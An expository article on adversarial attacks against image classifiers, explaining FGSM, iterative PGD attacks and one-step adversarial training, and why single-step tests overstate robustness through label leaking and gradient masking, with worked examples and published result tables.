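# Optimisation-based adversarial attacks and the weakness of one-step robustness tests

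## Adversarial perturbations and how they are searched for

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give it the wrong label. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had recognised the picture correctly now names some other object. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which was surprising because it showed how small a change was enough. Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the term. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them back to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of emails.

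Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after more than a decade of work on defences, neural networks are still far less robust than human vision. Researchers measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. The result therefore depends partly on the attack, which can be anything from one guess based on a single calculation to a search of hundreds of steps.

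### Logits, margins and budgets

The classifier receives an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The network computes a raw score f_c(x), the logit, for every class c and predicts the class with the largest logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

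For an input whose true class is y, the margin against a rival class k is

m_k(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x).

The classifier's answer is correct only when the margin, the true class's logit minus a rival's, is positive for every rival. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use attacks that minimise the smallest of these margins. They prefer it to the usual training loss because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input. With two classes, halving the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the true class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

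"Small" needs a measure. Two are in common use for a perturbation δ:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is ordinary Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size an attack may use in the stated norm. For CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A perturbation that uses this budget on all 3,072 values has ℓ2 length (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, so a budget must be stated with its norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of images, since a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than the file format can record. Current budgets are well above that level, and neither norm matches human perception closely, as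 Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Researchers still use these norms because they define the problem exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the setting highly limited but argue that a classifier that fails in it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

These attacks are mostly white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, using one forward and one backward pass. Each pass counts as one query. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the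 enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones, but withstanding a less informed attacker does not guarantee that it withstands a fully informed one.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label.

### Two search problems

An attacker would like a large error and a small perturbation, and these aims conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack methods, sort the existing attacks by which aim they turn into a constraint. A fixed-budget attack holds the size down and makes the error as bad as possible:

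maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A minimum-norm attack requires an error and makes the perturbation as small as possible:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f_k(x + δ) > f_y(x + δ) for some k ≠ y, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The condition x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image.

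Both problems are hard because a neural network's logits are neither convex nor concave in the input, so a local search can stop at a local optimum that is not the global one. The fixed-budget problem has the further difficulty that its usual loss, cross-entropy, is only a proxy for misclassification. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. If the loss is below log 2, the classification must be correct, because p exceeds one half. If the loss is above log C, where C is the number of classes, the classification must be wrong, because p is below 1/C and some other class has a higher probability. Between those values the classification may be right or wrong, so an attack can raise the loss without causing an error.

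A fixed-budget attack tests only whether it can find an adversarial example within one ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for each input, and these distances determine the share of inputs with d(x) > ε at every ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluations on the curve of this share against ε, because the ranking of two classifiers can reverse as ε grows and a comparison at a single ε doesn't show that.

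### What an attack can prove

A successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation exists within the budget, because anyone can measure δ, run the classifier on x + δ and see the wrong label, however the attacker found δ. A failed attack does not show whether no such perturbation exists or the attack missed one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore separates true robustness, which it lists as intractable to compute, from the failure of an attack, which it lists as easy to compute, and warns that an adversarial example may still be found later.

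Checking every allowed perturbation is infeasible. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10^3,780 candidate images. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

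Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers report the share that survives the attacks they ran. Some of the surviving inputs may still be breakable, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one. A better attack can lower this bound, as can running several attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The loss under a particular attack errs only towards making the model look safer than it is.

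Papers calculate the related figure, attack success rate, in different ways. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if it covers only the images the classifier originally labelled correctly, and 55% under the convention of Cinà and colleagues, who count the 100 original mistakes as successes at zero distance.

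Showing that a network has no adversarial perturbations below a certain size requires proof. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues proposed computing a Lipschitz constant for each layer, a number that limits how much the layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of these constants limits the network as a whole, and if it is small, it rules out adversarial perturbations below a certain size. For AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier of the period, the constants they list for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, which is so large that the bound rules out almost nothing. Later methods of proof give much tighter bounds, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most worked only for networks designed with the proof in mind, and that each proof covers only the particular inputs examined. Attacks have remained the practical test for most classifiers.

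### The L-BFGS search of 2013

The first method for finding these perturbations in deep networks was an optimisation method. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted minimum-norm problem: find the smallest change r, in ℓ2 norm, that makes the network give image x a chosen label l. Since they could not solve it exactly, they replaced the requirement of an error by a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^d.

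The loss is low when the network assigns label l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of r is penalised. For a given c, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the function's curvature and choose its steps. They then checked whether x + r had the label l and repeated the search with other values of c. A low c yields a successful change that may be larger than necessary. Raising c shrinks the change but may leave it short of the target, so the best value is the highest c that still succeeds. (Their paper says "minimum c", which fits the version of the formula in which c multiplies the loss.) The procedure would find the exact minimum for a convex loss, but for a neural network it finds only an approximation, which gives an upper bound on the smallest distance.

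The search found adversarial perturbations for every sample tried, on all the networks studied. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced a small network with two hidden layers to 0% accuracy on its training images. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and 0.058 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Random noise was far less damaging. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly labelled. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, and the changes were invisible to the eye.

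The search was slow because each image required an optimisation of many steps, repeated for each trial value of c. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that training on the resulting examples might improve a network, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged it impractical to run such a slow search inside the training loop.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had pictured these examples as rare pockets in a highly non-linear function. Goodfellow's group used the linear explanation to derive an attack that needs much less computation.

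Their argument starts with a linear score, wᵀx. A perturbation δ changes it by wᵀδ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If each δᵢ can range from −ε to ε, this sum is largest when δᵢ is ε where wᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If those weights average m in absolute size, the rise is εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of pixel values d even though none of them changes by more than ε. If the signs were chosen at random, the terms would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical effect would be about εm√d, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

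For a neural network, the same reasoning applies to a linear approximation of the loss around x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + gᵀδ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient.

The first term is fixed, so only gᵀδ matters, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

A one-step attack takes two queries, one forward and one backward pass. If the budget ε is measured in ℓ2 norm, the corresponding step is εg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient g.

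The method was effective against undefended networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% on a deeper maxout network. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15%, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These values of ε are large by later standards, and the results show only that the networks were fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues used the attack to support their linear explanation and to generate training examples quickly. Carlini and Wagner describe it as designed to be fast rather than optimal. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote that it "was never intended to be a strong attack".

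### A linear example

There is one setting in which FGSM is exactly right, and a case with three pixels shows both why and in what sense. Take two classes and a margin that depends on the perturbation by

m(δ) = 0.6 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃,

so that w = (3, −1, 2). The attacker needs to bring the margin from 0.6 down to zero; any further movement makes the label wrong. (The box constraint plays no part here.)

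Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the margin can fall by at most ε(3 + 1 + 2) = 6ε, so the smallest budget that reaches the boundary is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the sign step moves against w and gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This changes the margin by −0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.6, which is enough to reach the boundary, and no search could find a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation that does so.

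In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is along −w and has length 0.6/‖w‖₂ = 0.6/√14 ≈ 0.160. The sign step has length 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173, which is about 8% longer.

| Perturbation | δ | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (−0.100, 0.100, −0.100) | 0.100 | 0.173 |
| Step along −w | (−0.129, 0.043, −0.086) | 0.129 | 0.160 |

Each perturbation is the smallest possible in its own norm but larger than necessary in the other. The excess can be much larger than 8%, because the sign step changes an almost irrelevant pixel by as much as a decisive one. When nearly all the weight is on one of d pixels, the sign step's ℓ2 length approaches √d times the minimum.

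Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the exact case with logistic regression, a linear two-class model, on the task of telling 3s from 7s. The sign step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% on clean images to 99%. The step is not always exact for linear models with three or more classes, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. Its signs may therefore differ from those of the direction towards the rival that is easiest to reach.

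### Repeated steps and projection

When the loss is curved, a gradient computed at x is reliable only near x. The obvious repair is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call this the basic iterative method. Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

x_{t+1} = Clip{x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))},

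where α is the step size. The clipping moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value, and also keeps it within the valid range of the image. Kurakin and colleagues measured pixels from 0 to 255, used α = 1, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For ε = 8 that makes 10 steps, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its budget with a little to spare.

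Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same idea in more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))),

where Π is projection, the replacement of a point by the nearest point inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the pixel-by-pixel clipping just described. For an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation that has grown too long back to length ε, and the step usually follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point inside the budget and run the attack again from others, which gives a search that stalls in one place another chance elsewhere. Apart from the random start, Carlini and colleagues regard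 the basic iterative method and PGD as nearly identical, and they see little use in reporting both.

Running PGD for T steps from each of R starting points takes about 2TR queries, so 40 steps from 10 starts take about 800 queries per image, compared with two for FGSM. To see what the extra computation achieves, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment is good evidence that more restarts would have added little on those networks, but weaker evidence about other methods, which might follow a different loss or choose their steps differently. Mądry and colleagues allowed that isolated points of much higher loss could exist, and wrote that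 "we can never be certain" that an attack has found the worst example.

### A curved example

A margin that bends shows how a single step can go wrong. Let the attacker control one number δ, with a budget of 1, and let the margin be

m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ².

At δ = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −6. The linear approximation 1 − 6δ therefore predicts a margin of −5 after a full step to δ = 1. This is far too low, because the true margin falls only until halfway through the step and then climbs back.

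| δ | Linear prediction | True margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | −4.8 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −3.5 | −0.125 | 3 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | 6 |

FGSM steps straight to δ = 1, where the margin is 1 again and the label is correct, so an evaluator who relies on it records the input as robust. Yet the margin is negative for every δ between 0.5 − √3/6 ≈ 0.211 and 0.5 + √3/6 ≈ 0.789, which is more than half the length of the step. The gradient gave the right direction, but the step was too long, and a step of 0.25 in the same direction would have produced an error.

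The iterative methods easily find an adversarial perturbation if their steps are short. With α = 0.1, the margin falls from 1 to 0.46, then to 0.04, then to −0.26, so the third step produces a misclassification. With α = 1, repetition does not help. The first step lands on δ = 1, where the slope has changed sign, and the second returns to 0, so the search alternates forever between these two correctly labelled points. A trust-region method would shorten the step because the predicted margin of −5 is far from the actual margin of 1.

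Trying FGSM at several budgets would also expose the problem here. The attack succeeds at ε = 0.5 but fails at ε = 1, although the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does. True robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, so a rise in measured robust accuracy is evidence that the attack is defective. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for such rises, and checking that iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks.

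Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets, starting from ε = 2 (out of 255). Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32 and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, where the added noise makes pictures unrecognisable to people as well. If the loss were linear, a step sixteen times as long should have caused many more misclassifications. The basic iterative method, which can stop short of the edge and change direction, reduced accuracy more than FGSM for budgets below 48. An average over many images cannot show whether individual images were misclassified and then classified correctly again as the step grew, as in the example, but it does show that lengthening the single step did not help between ε = 2 and ε = 32.

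*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so along any straight line through the input space, their output consists of straight segments joined at kinks. The FGSM direction crossed significantly more kinks than random directions did, and an input and its FGSM example generally lay on different segments. This contradicts the strict claim that the network is linear between the two points. The one-step attack can still be useful, since a line with many slight kinks can be nearly straight.

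An FGSM step can miss adversarial perturbations because of its direction as well as its length. Mądry and colleagues observed that some of the perturbations PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they pointed partly against the direction in which the loss first rises. An FGSM step always has a positive inner product with that gradient, so it could not have reached those perturbations with any choice of ε.

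## Classifiers trained on one-step attacks, 2014 to 2017

Adversarial training tries to correct a network that mislabels FGSM examples by adding such examples to its training data with their correct labels. The L-BFGS search of 2013 was too slow for this, but FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image. Between 2014 and 2017, networks trained this way classified FGSM examples accurately, in several cases more accurately than clean images. Attacks with more steps then reduced their accuracy almost to zero.

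### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM example:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y).

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training, so that the examples always matched the current weights.

For a linear classifier this procedure is sound. Take two classes with labels y = ±1, a score wᵀx + b, and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))). FGSM is exact in this case, so the loss on the FGSM example,

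log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))),

is the true worst case. Training can reduce it only by making the classifier more robust. In a deep network, the FGSM example is merely an estimate of the worst case, so the training loss can also fall because the estimate has become worse.

The first results gave little reason to suspect this. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut the enlarged network's error rate on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Networks trained instead on random noise of the same size, each on a different kind, still mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples.

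Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made on one network also fool another. FGSM examples made on the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made with its own gradients. This result looks more significant now than it did then. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who works from a different network.

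### The same defence on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared several one-step attacks as sources of training examples and chose one that moves the image towards y_LL, the class the network considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)).

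Half of each batch of 32 images consisted of one-step adversarial examples. The ε for each example was drawn at random between 0 and 16 (out of 255), because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. This was odd, since a network that is truly robust at one ε is also robust at every smaller ε.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard network and an adversarially trained network under the one-step attack used in training and two iterated attacks. One iterated attack repeats the least-likely-class step, and the other is the basic iterative method. Both iterated attacks take 20 steps at ε = 16.

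| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | standard | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterated, least likely class | standard | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative method | standard | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
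| | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The trained network lost less than four points of accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16, so it looked nearly robust by that test. Repeating the same kind of step reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the undefended network's. Under the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the undefended network at every budget, with 23.2% accuracy at ε = 16. Both figures are upper bounds on the trained network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack at ε = 16, so only the lower one is informative.

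Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure openly. They also tried training on iterated examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. At ε = 16, FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% for examples from the iterated least-likely-class attack. They concluded that the attacks their network could not resist would be of little use to someone without access to its weights.

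### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had avoided FGSM as the source of training examples because a network trained on them classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.2% of attacked images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8.

Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation carries information about the true label. FGSM computes sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) from the true label y, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on the image's class. A one-step attack makes this pattern simple and predictable, so a network trained on such examples can learn to infer the class from it. They call this label leaking, and define an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies the one built without it.

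Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, as with the least-likely-class step, and also when the attack was iterated, presumably because iterated attacks produce more varied perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing robustness with FGSM in its original form and suggested computing the gradient for the network's predicted label instead. When they re-examined the MNIST classifier of 2014, they found that it had leaked labels too, at most 79 among 10,000 test images, but that the errors caused by the attack had hidden the leaking.

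Label leaking can inflate an FGSM score, but it does not explain the gap between 73.9% and 1.5%, because the least-likely-class attack never uses the true label.

### The degenerate solution

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the gap to the training objective. Ideally, adversarial training would choose the weights that minimise the average of the worst-case loss,

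max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

One-step training replaces this maximum with L(x_FGSM, y), the loss at the point that the one-step attack reaches. Since the attack uses the network's own gradient, the weights determine where that point lies as well as how high the loss is there. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore make the training loss small in two ways:

- L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(x + δ, y) ≈ 0, so that no perturbation in the budget does harm and the network is robust;
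- L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x + δ, y), so that harmful perturbations exist but the one-step attack does not reach them.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum and compare it with reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted. The curved margin of the previous section, positive at both ends of the FGSM step and negative in the middle, would perfectly satisfy the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues. This is an unintended form of gradient masking, in which an attack that follows the local gradient misses adversarial perturbations that exist nearby.

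It is less clear how ordinary training arrives at such a solution. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so a training update treats the perturbation as fixed and does not account for how it will change with the weights. The updates lower the loss only at the clean image and at the end of the FGSM step. They are not directed at making the gradient less useful to an attacker, but nothing in the objective prevents a ridge of high loss from forming between these points or beside them.

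Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared the average losses that FGSM and PGD could produce during training. After 4,000 iterations, the losses were close at ε = 8/255, so FGSM was still a reasonable substitute for the stronger attack. By iteration 60,000, the PGD loss was far higher. The logits for one-step and iterated examples began to diverge after about 8,000 iterations, whereas they stayed close throughout training in a network trained on PGD examples.

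Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several kinds of CIFAR-10 network. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less in a robust one. In a network with masked gradients, it rises steeply very close to the image and then drops, so a full-length step passes over the peak.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the same distortion in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. Averaged over 1,000 images, one step reached 19% of the loss reached by an iterated attack on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterated perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss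 surface had not simply become flat.

### A random step, and examples from other networks

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed the following attack, which they call R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α·sign(z), where z is Gaussian noise,

x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x′, y)), with the gradient taken at x′.

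The attack sets α = ε/2, so it uses half of the allowed change to each pixel for random noise. It still computes only one gradient, and the total change to each pixel is at most ε. If the loss were nearly linear, the noise would barely increase it, because the effects of random signs mostly cancel.

The table shows error rates in per cent at ε = 16/256 for the least-likely-class form of each attack. The last column gives the error rate on the most damaging set of one-step examples transferred from any of the other four networks in the study.

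| Network | Clean | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 31.0 |

For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Starting with the random step caused more errors than taking two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. On the other adversarially trained network, two gradient steps still worked better than the random start. The random step also strengthened the attack on undefended networks, but by much less.

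The defence did not hold against transferred examples, which are made without access to the target network's weights. Against both standard networks, the white-box attack, which uses those weights, was far stronger than the transferred ones, as expected. Against both adversarially trained networks, transferred examples caused about ten points more error than the white-box attack. Examples made on the adversarially trained networks were also weaker against undefended ones. On Inception v4, for instance, examples from the standard Inception v3 caused 39.2% error, while those from its adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. This shows that the training had made the attack itself weaker, because if it had only taught the network to recognise its own attack, those examples should have fooled other networks as well as before.

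Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST, using predicted labels to rule out label leaking, and found the same pattern in most architectures. Two networks were less affected. One had only fully connected layers and remained close to linear. The other randomly dropped input pixels during training, which probably made the perturbations more diverse.

Adding the random step to the training attack was not a cure. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples classified more than 90% of such examples correctly but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. (A tuned version of this training did much better in 2020, although it was liable to sudden collapse.)

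### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the network being trained also generates the attacks it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the training examples with other networks, which were already trained and kept fixed. Updates to the current network cannot weaken the perturbations that these fixed networks generate. Each batch used perturbations from either the current network or one of the fixed ones.

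The ensemble method partly fixed this problem. On Inception v3, the loss from the one-step attack was now 13% or 18% of the loss from the iterated attack, depending on the number of fixed networks, compared with 7% before. A two-step attack was again more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step. Resistance to transferred examples also improved. Across 20 attacks made on networks not used in training, the highest error rate for Inception ResNet v2 was 44.4% with standard training, 34.5% with ordinary one-step training and 27.0% with the ensemble method, whose clean error rate was 20.2%.

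The ensemble method did not stop iterated white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found error rates similar to those of the earlier adversarially trained network, whose accuracy under such an attack was 1.5%. They claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, and for a time the claim held up. Their Inception ResNet v2 placed first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on images that were easy by ImageNet standards. However, an average over attacks can hide low accuracy against particular ones. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but some of the submitted attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

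In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that other researchers had since made iterated examples transfer much better by adding momentum, altering the images during the attack, or drawing more of the gradient through a network's shortcut connections. The best of these attacks reduced the group's most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 73% under the group's strongest transferred attack in 2017. The 2017 figure for black-box robustness was also an upper bound, and it depended on how well attackers could transfer examples at the time.

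### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues kept the original objective, the average of the worst-case loss, and used a stronger attack to estimate the maximum. They justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause when the weights are θ. If a single perturbation δ* attains this maximum and the loss is smooth, then

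∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

A training update computed at the worst perturbation therefore lowers the worst-case loss, but one computed at an FGSM example far from the worst may not. The theorem does not strictly apply to these networks, whose loss functions are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues showed by experiment that training with PGD still works.

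They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, and a version with layers ten times as wide, on natural images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The budget was ε = 8 (out of 255), and the training attack took seven PGD steps of size 2. These are the resulting accuracies on all 10,000 test images, in per cent:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
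|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | natural | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | natural | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

An evaluator using only FGSM would rank the wide FGSM-trained network first, 39 points ahead of the PGD-trained one. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy is 0.0%, below even that of the naturally trained network. Its FGSM accuracy of 95.1% is also higher than its clean accuracy of 90.3%, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. The random step that had exposed the ImageNet networks did not help here, as accuracy was still 95.0% after it. Transferred PGD examples did reveal the weakness. Accuracy fell to 0.0% on examples made on an independently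 trained copy of the FGSM-trained network, and to 56.5% on examples from a naturally trained wide network.

Gomes later found the same pattern in networks trained at ε = 16/255. One trained on FGSM examples scored 88.5% against FGSM at that budget and 0.0% against PGD. It scored 1.0% against SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients and instead estimates slopes from the network's outputs on randomly changed images. At ε = 8/255 the results varied between training runs. One FGSM-trained network scored 27.5% against PGD, close to the 29.5% of a PGD-trained network, while another scored zero. This fits Mądry and colleagues' remark that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

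Some researchers still tested with FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can really achieve this, because any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) set out several checks for gradient masking and used PGD on MNIST, but it also compared defences on CIFAR-10 by FGSM accuracy, with the same attack settings in training and testing. Its adversarially trained baselines scored 79.3% at ε = 0.03 and 79.6% at ε = 0.3. It is hard to believe that a budget ten times larger would not reduce accuracy, and the wide network of Mądry and colleagues shows that such scores can be poor evidence of robustness.

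### How far PGD can be trusted

Mądry and colleagues had evidence from other attacks as well as from the restarts described in the previous section, which kept ending at similar losses. Their wide PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 PGD steps and 46.8% under 30 steps using a margin-based loss devised by Carlini and Wagner. They compared their position to cryptography, where systems need to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They instead assumed an attacker who could use only gradients of the loss.

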